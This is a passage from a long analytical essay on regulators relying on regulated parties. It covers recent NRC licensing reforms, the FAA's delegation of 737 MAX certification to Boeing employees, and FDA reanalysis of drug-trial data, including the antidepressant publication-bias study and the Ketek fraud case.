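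Separation may also leave the regulator short of expertise, as the Joint Committee's staff feared in the 1950s. The best engineers may prefer to design reactors, and the promoter may keep the laboratories. Japan's experience suggests that combining the two duties does not solve this problem, since its regulators lacked expertise even when they were inside the ministry.

### American reactor licensing since 2024

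Congress accepted part of the argument about delay when it passed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024, which required the NRC to revise its mission statement to include efficient licensing that does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Executive Order 14300 went further, setting an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and ordering a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as telling the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the promotional duty that Congress took away from the regulators in 1974.

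By late 2026 the NRC had carried out several parts of the order. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation. On 30 October, Newsroom America reported a final rule on hearings in which opponents contest a licence. The NRC now aims to resolve most of these hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

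In November the NRC also announced a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most useful. The Detroit breeder would still qualify for its attention, but the large reactors of the 1960s might not have, because they were bigger versions of familiar designs. The committee was the first to warn of a possible meltdown in those reactors.

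Meanwhile, the Department of Energy has begun authorising private companies' test reactors without an NRC licence. Another executive order of May 2025 set a goal of bringing three of them to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had met the goal with Unity, a reactor built by Deployable Energy. Aalo Atomics then brought a fourth reactor to criticality in what the department called a zero-power demonstration. A reactor at zero power produces almost no heat, so engineers learn little about emergency cooling from such a test. In August the department's reactor innovation centre chose 13 more projects from 12 companies for its Nuclear Energy Launch Pad (Patel, 2026, *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*).

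The department is both promoter and safety authority for these test reactors, as the AEC was. It has long approved reactors at its own laboratories, but its decisions may now also affect commercial plants. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations by the Energy Department or the Department of War. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC has promised to evaluate each commercial project independently. Its independence will depend on how much of the department's work NRC staff re-examine, and the 18-month limit gives them less time to do it.

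## Certification by the manufacturer's own employees and the Boeing 737 MAX

Employees of aircraft manufacturers make many of the FAA's findings for it. For decades, the FAA has therefore had to decide how much of their safety work to re-examine, as the NRC must with the Energy Department's reactor data.

A designee is a private person or organisation with authority to make official findings for a regulator. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a unit inside a company makes findings and issues certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA calls the employees who do this work unit members. Boeing had 1,399 of them in 2020, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing, according to *Analysis of the Organization Designation Authorization in Aircraft Certification* (Winkeler, de Andrade and de Oliveira, 2022).

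### From individual designees to company units

American aviation regulators first used private designees in 1927, when they appointed fifty doctors as medical examiners. They added engineers, factory inspectors and pilot examiners in 1940, according to an FAA chronology, and began to authorise whole companies in 1956. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the new FAA broad power to delegate. Each time the programme grew, the agency said designees would serve the public faster and cost the government less.

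In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks told a hearing that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The FAA's Administrator replied that using the private sector's technical skills was a practical necessity. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said that the problems it had seen generally came from how the FAA delegated work and seldom from the idea of delegation. People made similar arguments after the 737 MAX crashes.

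An advisory committee recommended the ODA programme in 1998, and the FAA adopted a rule creating it in 2005. In 2009 the agency ended its older company authorisations and issued the first under the new programme, including Boeing's. To qualify, a company had to have enough staff, facilities and experience with FAA rules, and had to write a procedures manual for its unit and get the FAA to approve it. The company then appointed its own unit members under FAA guidelines, so the FAA no longer chose everyone who acted on its behalf.

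The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) describes laws passed in 2012 and 2018 that encouraged the FAA to delegate more certification work to companies. The 2018 law told the FAA to set targets for making full use of its delegation powers. In 2015, government auditors had found that the FAA had no thorough way of working out how many staff it needed to oversee those companies.

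### How a delegated finding works

Under American law, the manufacturer must show that a design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Boeing's design engineers always do the first part. When the FAA delegates a finding, another Boeing employee, called a unit member, makes it on the FAA's behalf.

Certification starts with a plan that sets out which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. In January 2012 Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. The FAA agreed to amend the existing type certificate, so it reviewed only the changes and whatever they affected. Boeing and the FAA agreed on 93 certification plans.

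The FAA then chooses which work to keep. At first it kept 58 of the 93 plans and delegated 35, according to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The FAA based this division on what Boeing had told it about the design early in the project. The division changed over the next five years as the FAA revised its view of the design and of Boeing's ability to manage the work.

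For a delegated item, the design engineers produce their analysis or test results, and a unit member checks them against the regulation and may also watch the test. During this work, the member is legally separate from Boeing and must follow FAA policy as an FAA engineer would. If satisfied, the member signs a statement of compliance on an FAA form.

Elizabeth Pasztor, the lead administrator of Boeing's unit, wrote to the FAA branch that oversees Boeing to resubmit a plan for certifying the software in the 737's flight control computer (Pasztor, 2019). She was also a Boeing vice president, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

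FAA staff audit the unit, attend some of its tests and inspections, and can take part in flight tests. Boeing must also audit the unit every year. The FAA may reopen, change or reverse any delegated decision and can withdraw the unit's authority at any time. In practice, FAA staff mostly supervise the people who make the findings and see the evidence behind a finding only if they have a reason to ask for it.

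### The argument for delegation

Supporters of delegation point out that the FAA can't employ enough engineers to check everything, and that the company's engineers know the design better than any outsider could. They also assume that unit members can act independently of their employer, and that the FAA can tell in advance which findings it should not delegate. If these assumptions hold, delegation lets the FAA's experts spend their time on the most dangerous and unfamiliar parts of an aircraft.

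The FAA would want to delegate because it is short of staff and the company knows more than the agency does, but neither reason makes delegation safe. Even a well-informed unit member is little use as a check if they cannot refuse their boss. Giving FAA engineers more time also does little good if nobody has told them which system is dangerous.

The FAA could not do all of the unit's work itself at its present budget, and would have to grow enormously to do so. In 2021 its whole certification service had about 1,350 people to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers, fewer people than Boeing had in its unit. But Congress sets the budget, and the FAA would need many fewer engineers to supervise the unit closely than to do all of its work. In 2021 the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 47 staff for about 1,500 company delegates, or one for every 32. Only 25 of the 47 were engineers or technical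 project managers.

Boeing's engineers knew more about the MAX than the FAA did, but that knowledge was unevenly spread within the company. House investigators concluded that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved its new flight-control software without fully understanding it.

### How Boeing changed MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft's nose rose and fell in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal surface of the tail to push the nose down without pilot input.

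Boeing first designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres that airline pilots would rarely encounter. In March 2016, two months after the MAX's first test flight, Boeing changed the design so that MCAS would also operate at lower speeds, in normal flight.

MCAS detected whether the nose was too high using a small vane on the side of the fuselage that measures the direction of the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. If the pilots raised the nose again, the software waited five seconds and pushed it back down, and it repeated this for as long as the sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

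A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, MCAS was responding to a false sensor reading. On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor showed the nose about 75 degrees up, while the other showed a normal climb. The first three safety issues the FAA (2022) listed from its review before letting the MAX fly again were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the tail.

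### What the FAA knew

Boeing began to play down MCAS three years before it changed the design. Company minutes from 2013 recorded a decision to portray MCAS as a modification to an existing flight control system, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, which the aviation writer Negroni quotes in *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*. Negroni concludes that Boeing wanted to avoid closer scrutiny during certification.

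The decision worked because the FAA depends on the manufacturer to say which changes to an older model are significant. In another report in 2021, the Inspector General found that FAA reviewers had paid little attention to MCAS because Boeing had not listed it among the significant changes. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, calls this a key finding. The FAA's choice of which work to keep rather than delegate therefore depended on how accurately Boeing described the aircraft.

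The FAA at first reserved the right to do its own review of MCAS, according to the Insurance Journal (2020). In September 2016 it delegated to Boeing the review of the flight control computer, including the logic that controlled MCAS. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful six months earlier, and the FAA certified the aircraft about six months later, in March 2017.

The FAA's own test pilots, who were flying the MAX that summer, already knew that MCAS now worked at lower speeds. Boeing had also mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff, though it played down the significance. The Inspector General found that key FAA people still did not understand how and when MCAS activated. Boeing's lack of candour is therefore only part of the explanation, because people in one FAA office knew the most important fact while another office was handing the review back to the company.

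In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities similarly found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and too limited a role to judge Boeing's certification work independently, as Aerospace Testing International reported.

FAA engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash. They questioned Boeing at a series of meetings in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX had entered service. They concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and they never finished it because they "considered it overtaken by events".

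### Who judged the hazard

In a safety assessment, engineers identify what could fail and rate how serious each failure would be, which determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing's engineers gave the FAA their formal assessment of MCAS only a few months before certification, according to The Nation's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. FAA managers told the Inspector General that such timing was not unusual. By then, a finding that MCAS needed a second sensor would have meant redesigning an aircraft close to delivery.

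The assessment left out Boeing's key assumptions about how pilots would react. Those assumptions mattered most because Boeing was relying on the crew to correct a false activation. House investigators found that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS and had removed references to it. They also examined a test scenario in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result "catastrophic".

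An FAA engineer doing the review might also have missed the danger if the documents left out the assumptions. Delegating the review made this more likely, because the people with authority to ask for those assumptions worked for Boeing, which had left them out.

In late November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA calculated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its limit of one per ten million. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. It decided that Boeing must redesign MCAS, but let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime with a new procedure for pilots. The second crash came just over three months later. Government staff had done this analysis themselves, and the mistake was in how the agency acted on the result.

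### Unit members and their employer

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in a 2021 audit that Boeing's unit did not ensure that its staff were "adequately independent". According to World of Aviation's report on the audit, the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it as a member of the unit. Even an honest engineer is unlikely to catch a mistake in their own reasoning when reviewing a design they worked on.

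The auditors also documented cases of Boeing managers pressing unit members to find a design compliant "without sufficient time to perform a review". Boeing and the FAA had identified undue pressure at several company sites, and the FAA took formal compliance action over it in November 2018, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*.

The link between this pressure and the crashes is weaker than critics of delegation often suggest. The Inspector General's 2020 report found evidence of pressure while Boeing was certifying the MAX, but none of the problems it described related directly to work on that aircraft. In 2022, Winkeler and colleagues still considered the ODA's role in the accidents unclear. The stronger evidence against delegation in the MAX case is that Boeing decided how to describe MCAS, and its description influenced what everyone who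 relied on it, including the FAA, thought worth checking.

FAA employees were under pressure as well. The 2021 audit found that engineers in the Boeing oversight office worked in a culture "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules". Working for the government does not protect engineers from that pressure when the agency's leaders and Congress are asking for faster approvals.

### Three verdicts on the same process

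The Special Committee gave the fullest defence of the system in January 2020. Its members were aviation and safety experts whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed after the second crash. They concluded that the certification process was effective and had helped to make American aviation the safest in the world. They also argued that delegation encourages innovation and lets the FAA "focus its attention on the most critical certification areas" (quoted in Winkeler and colleagues).

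In support, the committee pointed out that the air carrier fatality rate had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. This is a real achievement, but the rate is weak evidence about the MAX because it excludes deaths on foreign airlines, even when American regulators approved the aircraft's design. Both MAX crashes happened on foreign airlines within the 2019 fiscal year. American airlines carry about a billion passengers a year, so including the 346 people killed in those crashes would raise the rate to about 35.

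The committee also asked a wide range of experts whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate. All of them said no, arguing that the FAA would have spent much of the extra effort on parts that had flown for years. They may be right about the unchanged parts, but a new certificate would have removed one advantage of calling MCAS a small modification, and the committee itself wanted closer study of how a changed part affects the rest of the aircraft. The committee described its work as a collaborative review that was not meant to find fault, and it relied heavily on interviews with FAA and Boeing staff.

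The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee investigated for 18 months, received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. In their report, published in September 2020, they blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the regulations. The House staff accepted this, and took the two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months as proof that the regulations were flawed.

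A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General supports the House staff on this point. The auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that weaknesses in the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an old model, and the agency had not yet focused its oversight of Boeing's unit on the greatest risks. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations. The Inspector General still lists two as open, including one to update the rule the FAA used to review the MAX, which covers changes to existing aircraft.

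A company can also influence a test that government staff run. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### The 2020 reform Act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but addressed several of the failures on the MAX, and it repealed the 2018 provisions that had pushed the FAA to delegate more.

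The Act responds to MCAS most directly by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. They must describe certain automated systems, how those systems can fail, and any poor handling that the aircraft needs software to correct, which is almost exactly why Boeing added MCAS. They must keep disclosing as they learn more, and the FAA can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The FAA must also check at several points during certification whether a system is novel or unusual, which should make it harder for a change like the one in March 2016 to pass unnoticed.

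The law now requires the FAA to review and approve a company's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a finding of compliance or the review of a system safety assessment. If this rule had applied to the MAX, the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond before delegating the review of MCAS.

Since January 2022 the Act has required the FAA to approve or reject each person a company nominates to its unit, although the company can let some nominees work for up to 30 days while they wait. The Act also makes it illegal for a company to put undue pressure on unit members or give them conflicting work. It bans bonuses for FAA employees that depend on meeting certification deadlines, and it authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff at the agency.

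These rules work only if someone notices a breach. The FAA can fine a company for hiding information only if it finds out, and with the MAX, the FAA learned most of what it needed to know after 189 people had died. Pressure on a unit member is also hard to prove when it comes as a small pay rise or a dull assignment.

### The 2024 expert panel

The Act required an independent panel to review companies that use delegation for airliners. The panel began work in March 2023 and concentrated on Boeing. Its members held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and analysed seven employee surveys. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, released in February 2024, contains the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

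Boeing had moved the management of its unit away from the design engineers in 2021 and created an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022. The panel agreed that these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide who is furloughed. A unit member's company supervisor, who had power over the member's pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of the member's work for the FAA. Some engineers still answered to their old supervisors despite the new formal reporting lines.

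When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, the company supplied none, and the panel concluded that Boeing wasn't actively monitoring the reforms. The panel also heard that experienced unit members were leaving without being replaced. This weakens the argument that company engineers know best, because a company can lose that knowledge when experienced people leave.

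The FAA had caused some of the trouble itself. FAA employees described cases in which the agency's managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member who takes an unpopular position and then sees the regulator side with the company has little reason to take such a position again. In other cases, FAA staff asked unit members to report on matters outside their delegated work, such as the company's suppliers, which put them in the awkward position of informing on their employer.

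The panel worked under two non-disclosure agreements, one with the FAA and one with Boeing. The agreements made it harder for members to use assistants and barred them from including proprietary information in their report. Boeing had stamped every document it supplied as proprietary, so readers can't check many of the panel's conclusions against the evidence. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

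Congress had asked the panel to study safety culture and management, not to investigate particular accidents. The panel's report is good evidence about whether unit members felt free to object, but it doesn't show how often they had approved a design they should have rejected. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

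### The European alternative

European law also relies on the manufacturer's engineers but doesn't treat them as government representatives. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the whole design organisation, and the company is then responsible for showing that its designs comply. Winkeler and colleagues explain that the company must verify all its compliance evidence using its own procedures, while a separate internal system monitors the entire process. An American unit checks only part of the evidence and uses the FAA's procedures.

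EASA can accept the company's documents without further verification, or investigate any of them. If it finds a breach that could affect safety, the company must demonstrate a correction within 21 working days. Winkeler and colleagues argue that this makes the company more accountable, because a manufacturer whose employees make findings for the FAA may feel less responsible for them.

Legal responsibility is clearer in the European system, but the company still pays its internal monitors, and EASA must still rely on the company's information to decide what to investigate. The MAX case does not show which system is better at catching such a flaw, partly because European regulators generally accepted FAA approval of American aircraft.

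### Boeing's return to issuing airworthiness certificates

In 2019, after the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems. FAA inspectors issued the certificates instead. Boeing's unit kept other delegated powers, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed the unit's authorisation for three years.

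From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that its findings about production quality over the previous eight months were comparable to Boeing's, and that Boeing could issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. FAA inspectors would continue to audit the factories and spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

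Boeing's unit issues airworthiness certificates on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA can take this power back, as it did twice before. The change is still commonly described as allowing Boeing to resume "self-certifying" its jets, as in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

Alternating weeks between Boeing and the FAA was a sensible way to test this kind of delegation. Both were checking similar aircraft from the same factories, so a large difference in their findings would have suggested that one was more lenient. But similar findings could mean that both were missing the same defects. The FAA was issuing every MAX certificate when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines MAX that lost a panel in flight months later, in January 2024. Boeing's staff also knew during the trial that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, so they may have been more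 careful than they will be in an ordinary week.

The comparison covered only the final check of each finished aircraft against the approved design. That design included MCAS, so an inspector checking a new MAX in 2018 would have found that the dangerous software conformed to the design.

A certificate can also be wrong because the company hid a departure from the approved design. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, wrote to the Inspector General that Boeing had knowingly built MAX aircraft that did not match their approved design and concealed this for more than a year. FAA inspectors gave some protection against this by examining half of the output themselves, in alternating weeks.

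The FAA would have to give its own engineers and Boeing's unit members the same evidence and compare their conclusions to test delegated design findings in the same way. It would have far fewer cases to compare, since a factory finishes dozens of aircraft a month while certifying a new model takes years. Mistakes would also take longer to appear, as with the MAX, which carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash.

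## Company-run drug trials and the regulator's own analysis of the data

In drug regulation, company and government experts already judge the same evidence. After a company analyses its trial data, FDA statisticians do their own analysis of the same data, called a reanalysis. They can correct the company's choice of a method that favours the drug, but they depend on what the doctors in the trial recorded.

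### Why the sponsor runs the trials

Congress requires the applicant to prove that its drug works, and the applicant pays for the studies whether or not they succeed. The FDA could hardly run all these studies itself. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, excluding studies of drugs that failed. Even if the FDA ran only the most important trials, it would have to decide which companies' drugs deserved public money and patients, and it would end up judging trials it had designed.

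The company sponsoring a drug trial gains from a good result and makes most of the decisions that could produce one. It proposes the dose, the comparison treatment and the outcome to measure, and it recruits the doctors. These choices can bias a trial even if the company falsifies nothing, so the FDA tries to settle them before anyone knows the results.

### What the sponsor must settle in advance

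The sponsor submits its plan for human testing in an investigational new drug application. Testing may begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing. Companies could once also sell a drug if the FDA did not object, but they now need its approval. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA proposed a pilot programme in which sponsors would prepare these applications with research institutions and submit them in stages, partly to reduce the need for holds.

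The sponsor and the FDA then discuss the primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial has succeeded. The agency's June 2026 draft guide for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, asks them to discuss their approach with the agency by the end of phase 2, the mid-stage trials that come before the large ones. The FDA prefers endpoints that measure how patients feel, function or survive.

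The sponsor must also specify its main analysis in advance, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. If a company measured 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each had a 2.5 per cent chance of looking like a success, the chance of at least one apparent success would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.975^20). Naming one outcome beforehand would keep that chance at 2.5 per cent.

To keep the comparison fair, the trial also assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so that the groups start out alike, and where possible neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which. With some drugs, patients can tell from the side effects that they are not taking the placebo. The FDA warns that such a trial may be unusable if its endpoint is something like the distance a patient walks in six minutes, which can depend on how hard the patient tries.

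When the trial ends, the sponsor sends the FDA a record for each patient in standard electronic formats. ECA Academy's *EMA's Q&As on Raw Data from Clinical Trials* names these formats as the Study Data Tabulation Model, for the observations, and the Analysis Data Model, for the files used in calculations. A statistician can use both to trace a reported result back to individual patients. FDA inspectors also visit some of the clinics and compare the submitted data with the patients' original records.

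### What an FDA statistician does with the data

The regulator's statistician usually starts by repeating the sponsor's main analysis from the patient records, to check whether it gives the reported result and follows the plan. The harder work is finding out how much the result depends on assumptions, especially about patients who left the trial early.

In a hypothetical trial, 200 patients receive a drug and 200 receive a placebo. In the drug group, 170 patients complete the trial and 60 of them respond to treatment. In the placebo group, 190 complete it and 50 respond. Nobody knows whether the 30 patients who left the drug group and the 10 who left the placebo group would have responded, so the drug's apparent benefit depends heavily on what the statistician assumes about them.

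| Assumption about patients who left | Response on drug | Response on placebo | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60 of 170 (35.3%) | 50 of 190 (26.3%) | 9.0 |
| All of them failed | 60 of 200 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 5.0 |
| All of them responded at the rate of placebo patients who stayed | 33.9% | 26.3% | 7.6 |
| Those on the drug failed, those on placebo responded | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0 |
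| Those on the drug responded, those on placebo failed | 90 of 200 (45%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 20.0 |

A sponsor would prefer the first row, but leaving patients out undoes the random assignment. If the drug makes some patients ill and they leave, the analysis compares the people who could tolerate it with nearly everyone who took the placebo. Counting the missing patients as failures keeps the original groups intact. It also shows what a doctor would want to know, how many of the patients who start the drug will benefit. It can be too harsh, since someone who left because they moved house might have responded.

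A common standard for success is a result that a useless drug would produce by chance no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. On an ordinary test of two proportions, that probability is about 3.2 per cent for the nine-point gap, which narrowly misses the standard, and about 13 per cent for the five-point gap. Chance would produce the difference in dropout, 15 per cent against 5 per cent, much less often than either gap. The best-supported finding in this trial is therefore that patients on the drug were more likely to stop treatment, and the statistician would want to know why.

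The two extreme rows are unlikely, but they give the range that the data alone can establish, a benefit of between 0 and 20 points. A statistician looks for the assumptions that would change the conclusion and asks whether they are plausible. A plan fixed in advance prevents the sponsor from choosing a row after seeing the table, but it can't recover the missing outcomes. The FDA says that extensive dropout can disqualify even a randomised, placebo-controlled trial.

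### Antidepressants in FDA files and medical journals

FDA reviewers also see trials that companies never publish. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) measured how far the medical journals differed from the agency's files. Turner and colleagues obtained FDA reviews of 74 studies of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, searched for matching journal articles, and compared the outcomes in each.

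The FDA had judged 38 of the studies positive, and journals published all but one of them. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, wrongly suggested success. Journals reported the other three in line with the FDA's judgement. In the published literature, 94 per cent of the trials appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51 per cent in the FDA's analysis.

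The researchers also compared effect sizes, which measure the difference between drug and placebo relative to the spread in patients' scores. In an interview with The Carlat Report, they put the combined effect at 0.31 in the FDA data and 0.41 in the journals, an exaggeration of 32 per cent overall and of 11 to 69 per cent for individual drugs. According to Psychiatric News, every drug still did better than placebo in the FDA data, so the study does not show that the agency approved ineffective drugs.

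The study shows the value of seeing every trial and holding each to its original plan. Reanalysis of one trial's data would not have revealed that another had failed. The study could not establish whether the missing results went unpublished because companies did not submit them or because journals rejected them. The FDA had all the results, but most doctors prescribing the drugs did not.

### Fabricated data in the telithromycin trial

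Reanalysis cannot fix a trial whose records are false. If a doctor invents a patient with plausible test results, a statistician's calculations will be correct but based on false data.

Aventis applied in March 2000 to sell the antibiotic telithromycin as Ketek, and the FDA refused 15 months later, according to a newspaper account quoted by Health Care Renewal (2006). The agency feared the drug could damage the liver, so it wanted more evidence on safety. Aventis then ran Study 3014, which enrolled about 24,000 patients according to Senate testimony cited by Pringle (2010). One of the trial's doctors later received a 57-month prison sentence for fraud.

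The FDA division that investigates trial sites reported in March 2004 that the study involved "multiple instances of fraud". *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that the division could not vouch for the data from any site. The FDA approved the drug, Ketek, in April. It had earlier asked a committee of outside advisers to consider the application without telling them about the problems. Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence* reports that FDA officials later said they had withheld this information to protect a continuing investigation.

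The officials also said they had not relied on the study, and had read it only for findings that would count "against the drug". This is a sensible way to use suspect data, because a doctor who invents healthy patients may hide a danger but is unlikely to make a safe drug look dangerous. The FDA still needed evidence of safety, so it turned to reports of side effects from Germany and France, where the drug was already on sale.

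FDA staff disagreed over what those reports showed. The agency treated the lack of a signal of acute liver failure as confirmation that the drug was safe. According to The Pump Handle (2006), David Graham, an FDA scientist, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the data could not have revealed the problem. David Ross, the drug's primary reviewer, said the data needed to show safety "was just not there". He also alleged that managers had pressed reviewers to change their conclusions.

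Graham's argument is hard to answer, because detecting rare harms takes very large numbers of patients. If a drug caused liver failure in one patient in 20,000, an honest trial that gave it to 12,000 people would still have about a 55 per cent chance of producing no cases (e^−0.6). Reports from ordinary medical practice cover more people, but they depend on doctors recognising a side effect and reporting it. By 2006 doctors had described three cases of severe liver damage in patients taking telithromycin. One patient died and another needed a transplant.

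In October 2007 the FDA sent the company, by then Sanofi-Aventis, a warning letter accusing it of knowingly submitting data from doctors who had broken the agency's rules. Barnes (2007) reported in *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* that the company denied failing to act on known fraud. Government investigators had identified the fraud before approval, but the agency then failed by keeping the finding from its advisers and continuing to cite the study. In a 2006 letter, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee complained that the FDA's website still listed the fraudulent trial in its safety information two years later.

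### Europe's raw-data pilot

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has long relied more on the sponsor's own analysis. The EMA (2022) said it based its assessments mainly on clinical summaries and study reports. Companies could also supply individual records as PDF listings, but these are difficult to analyse. Assessors could request electronic data but did not receive them by default (Rueckbeil, 2024, *Clinical trials raw data pilot*). A European assessor could have questioned the nine-point gap in the invented trial, but would usually have had to ask the company for the alternative calculations.

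The EMA launched a pilot in July 2022 to find out whether its assessors should analyse patient-level data themselves. It planned to cover about ten applications over two to three years, and companies and assessment teams took part voluntarily. It accepted data packages that companies had prepared for other regulators, which limited the extra work. EFSPI's *Submission of individual patient data from clinical trials* lists three options for who does the analysis: the national assessment team, the EMA's own staff or a contractor.

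In December 2023 the EMA surveyed the pilot's 60 participants, and more than 60 per cent responded (*Clinical study data pilot*, 2024). Respondents saw value in the data, and the EMA extended the pilot "until further notice" (Pink Sheet, *EU Extends Pilot On Using Raw Data In Medicines Reviews*). By June 2025 it was preparing for possible routine use of the data. The European Commission's proposal to reform EU drug law would also have companies submit the data with every initial application.

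The survey is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the companies and assessors volunteered. A stronger test would give the same application to two teams, one with the patient-level data and one without, and compare their conclusions. The number of approvals that changed would matter less than the number of errors found, because most sponsors' analyses are presumably sound.

### One main trial instead of two

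While Europe considers examining each trial more closely, the FDA is moving towards requiring fewer trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and the head of its biologics centre, Vinay Prasad, announced in a journal article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, that one main trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Former senior FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

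The draft guide of June 2026 set out the idea more formally and was open for public comment until 22 September. The confirmatory evidence might come from trials in a related disease, from similar drugs or from knowledge of how the drug works. Law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that FDA staff may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas previously the company had to justify leaving it out.

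The change is smaller in practice than it sounds, because Congress has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had a single main trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan found that from 2017, approvals were most often supported by one study.

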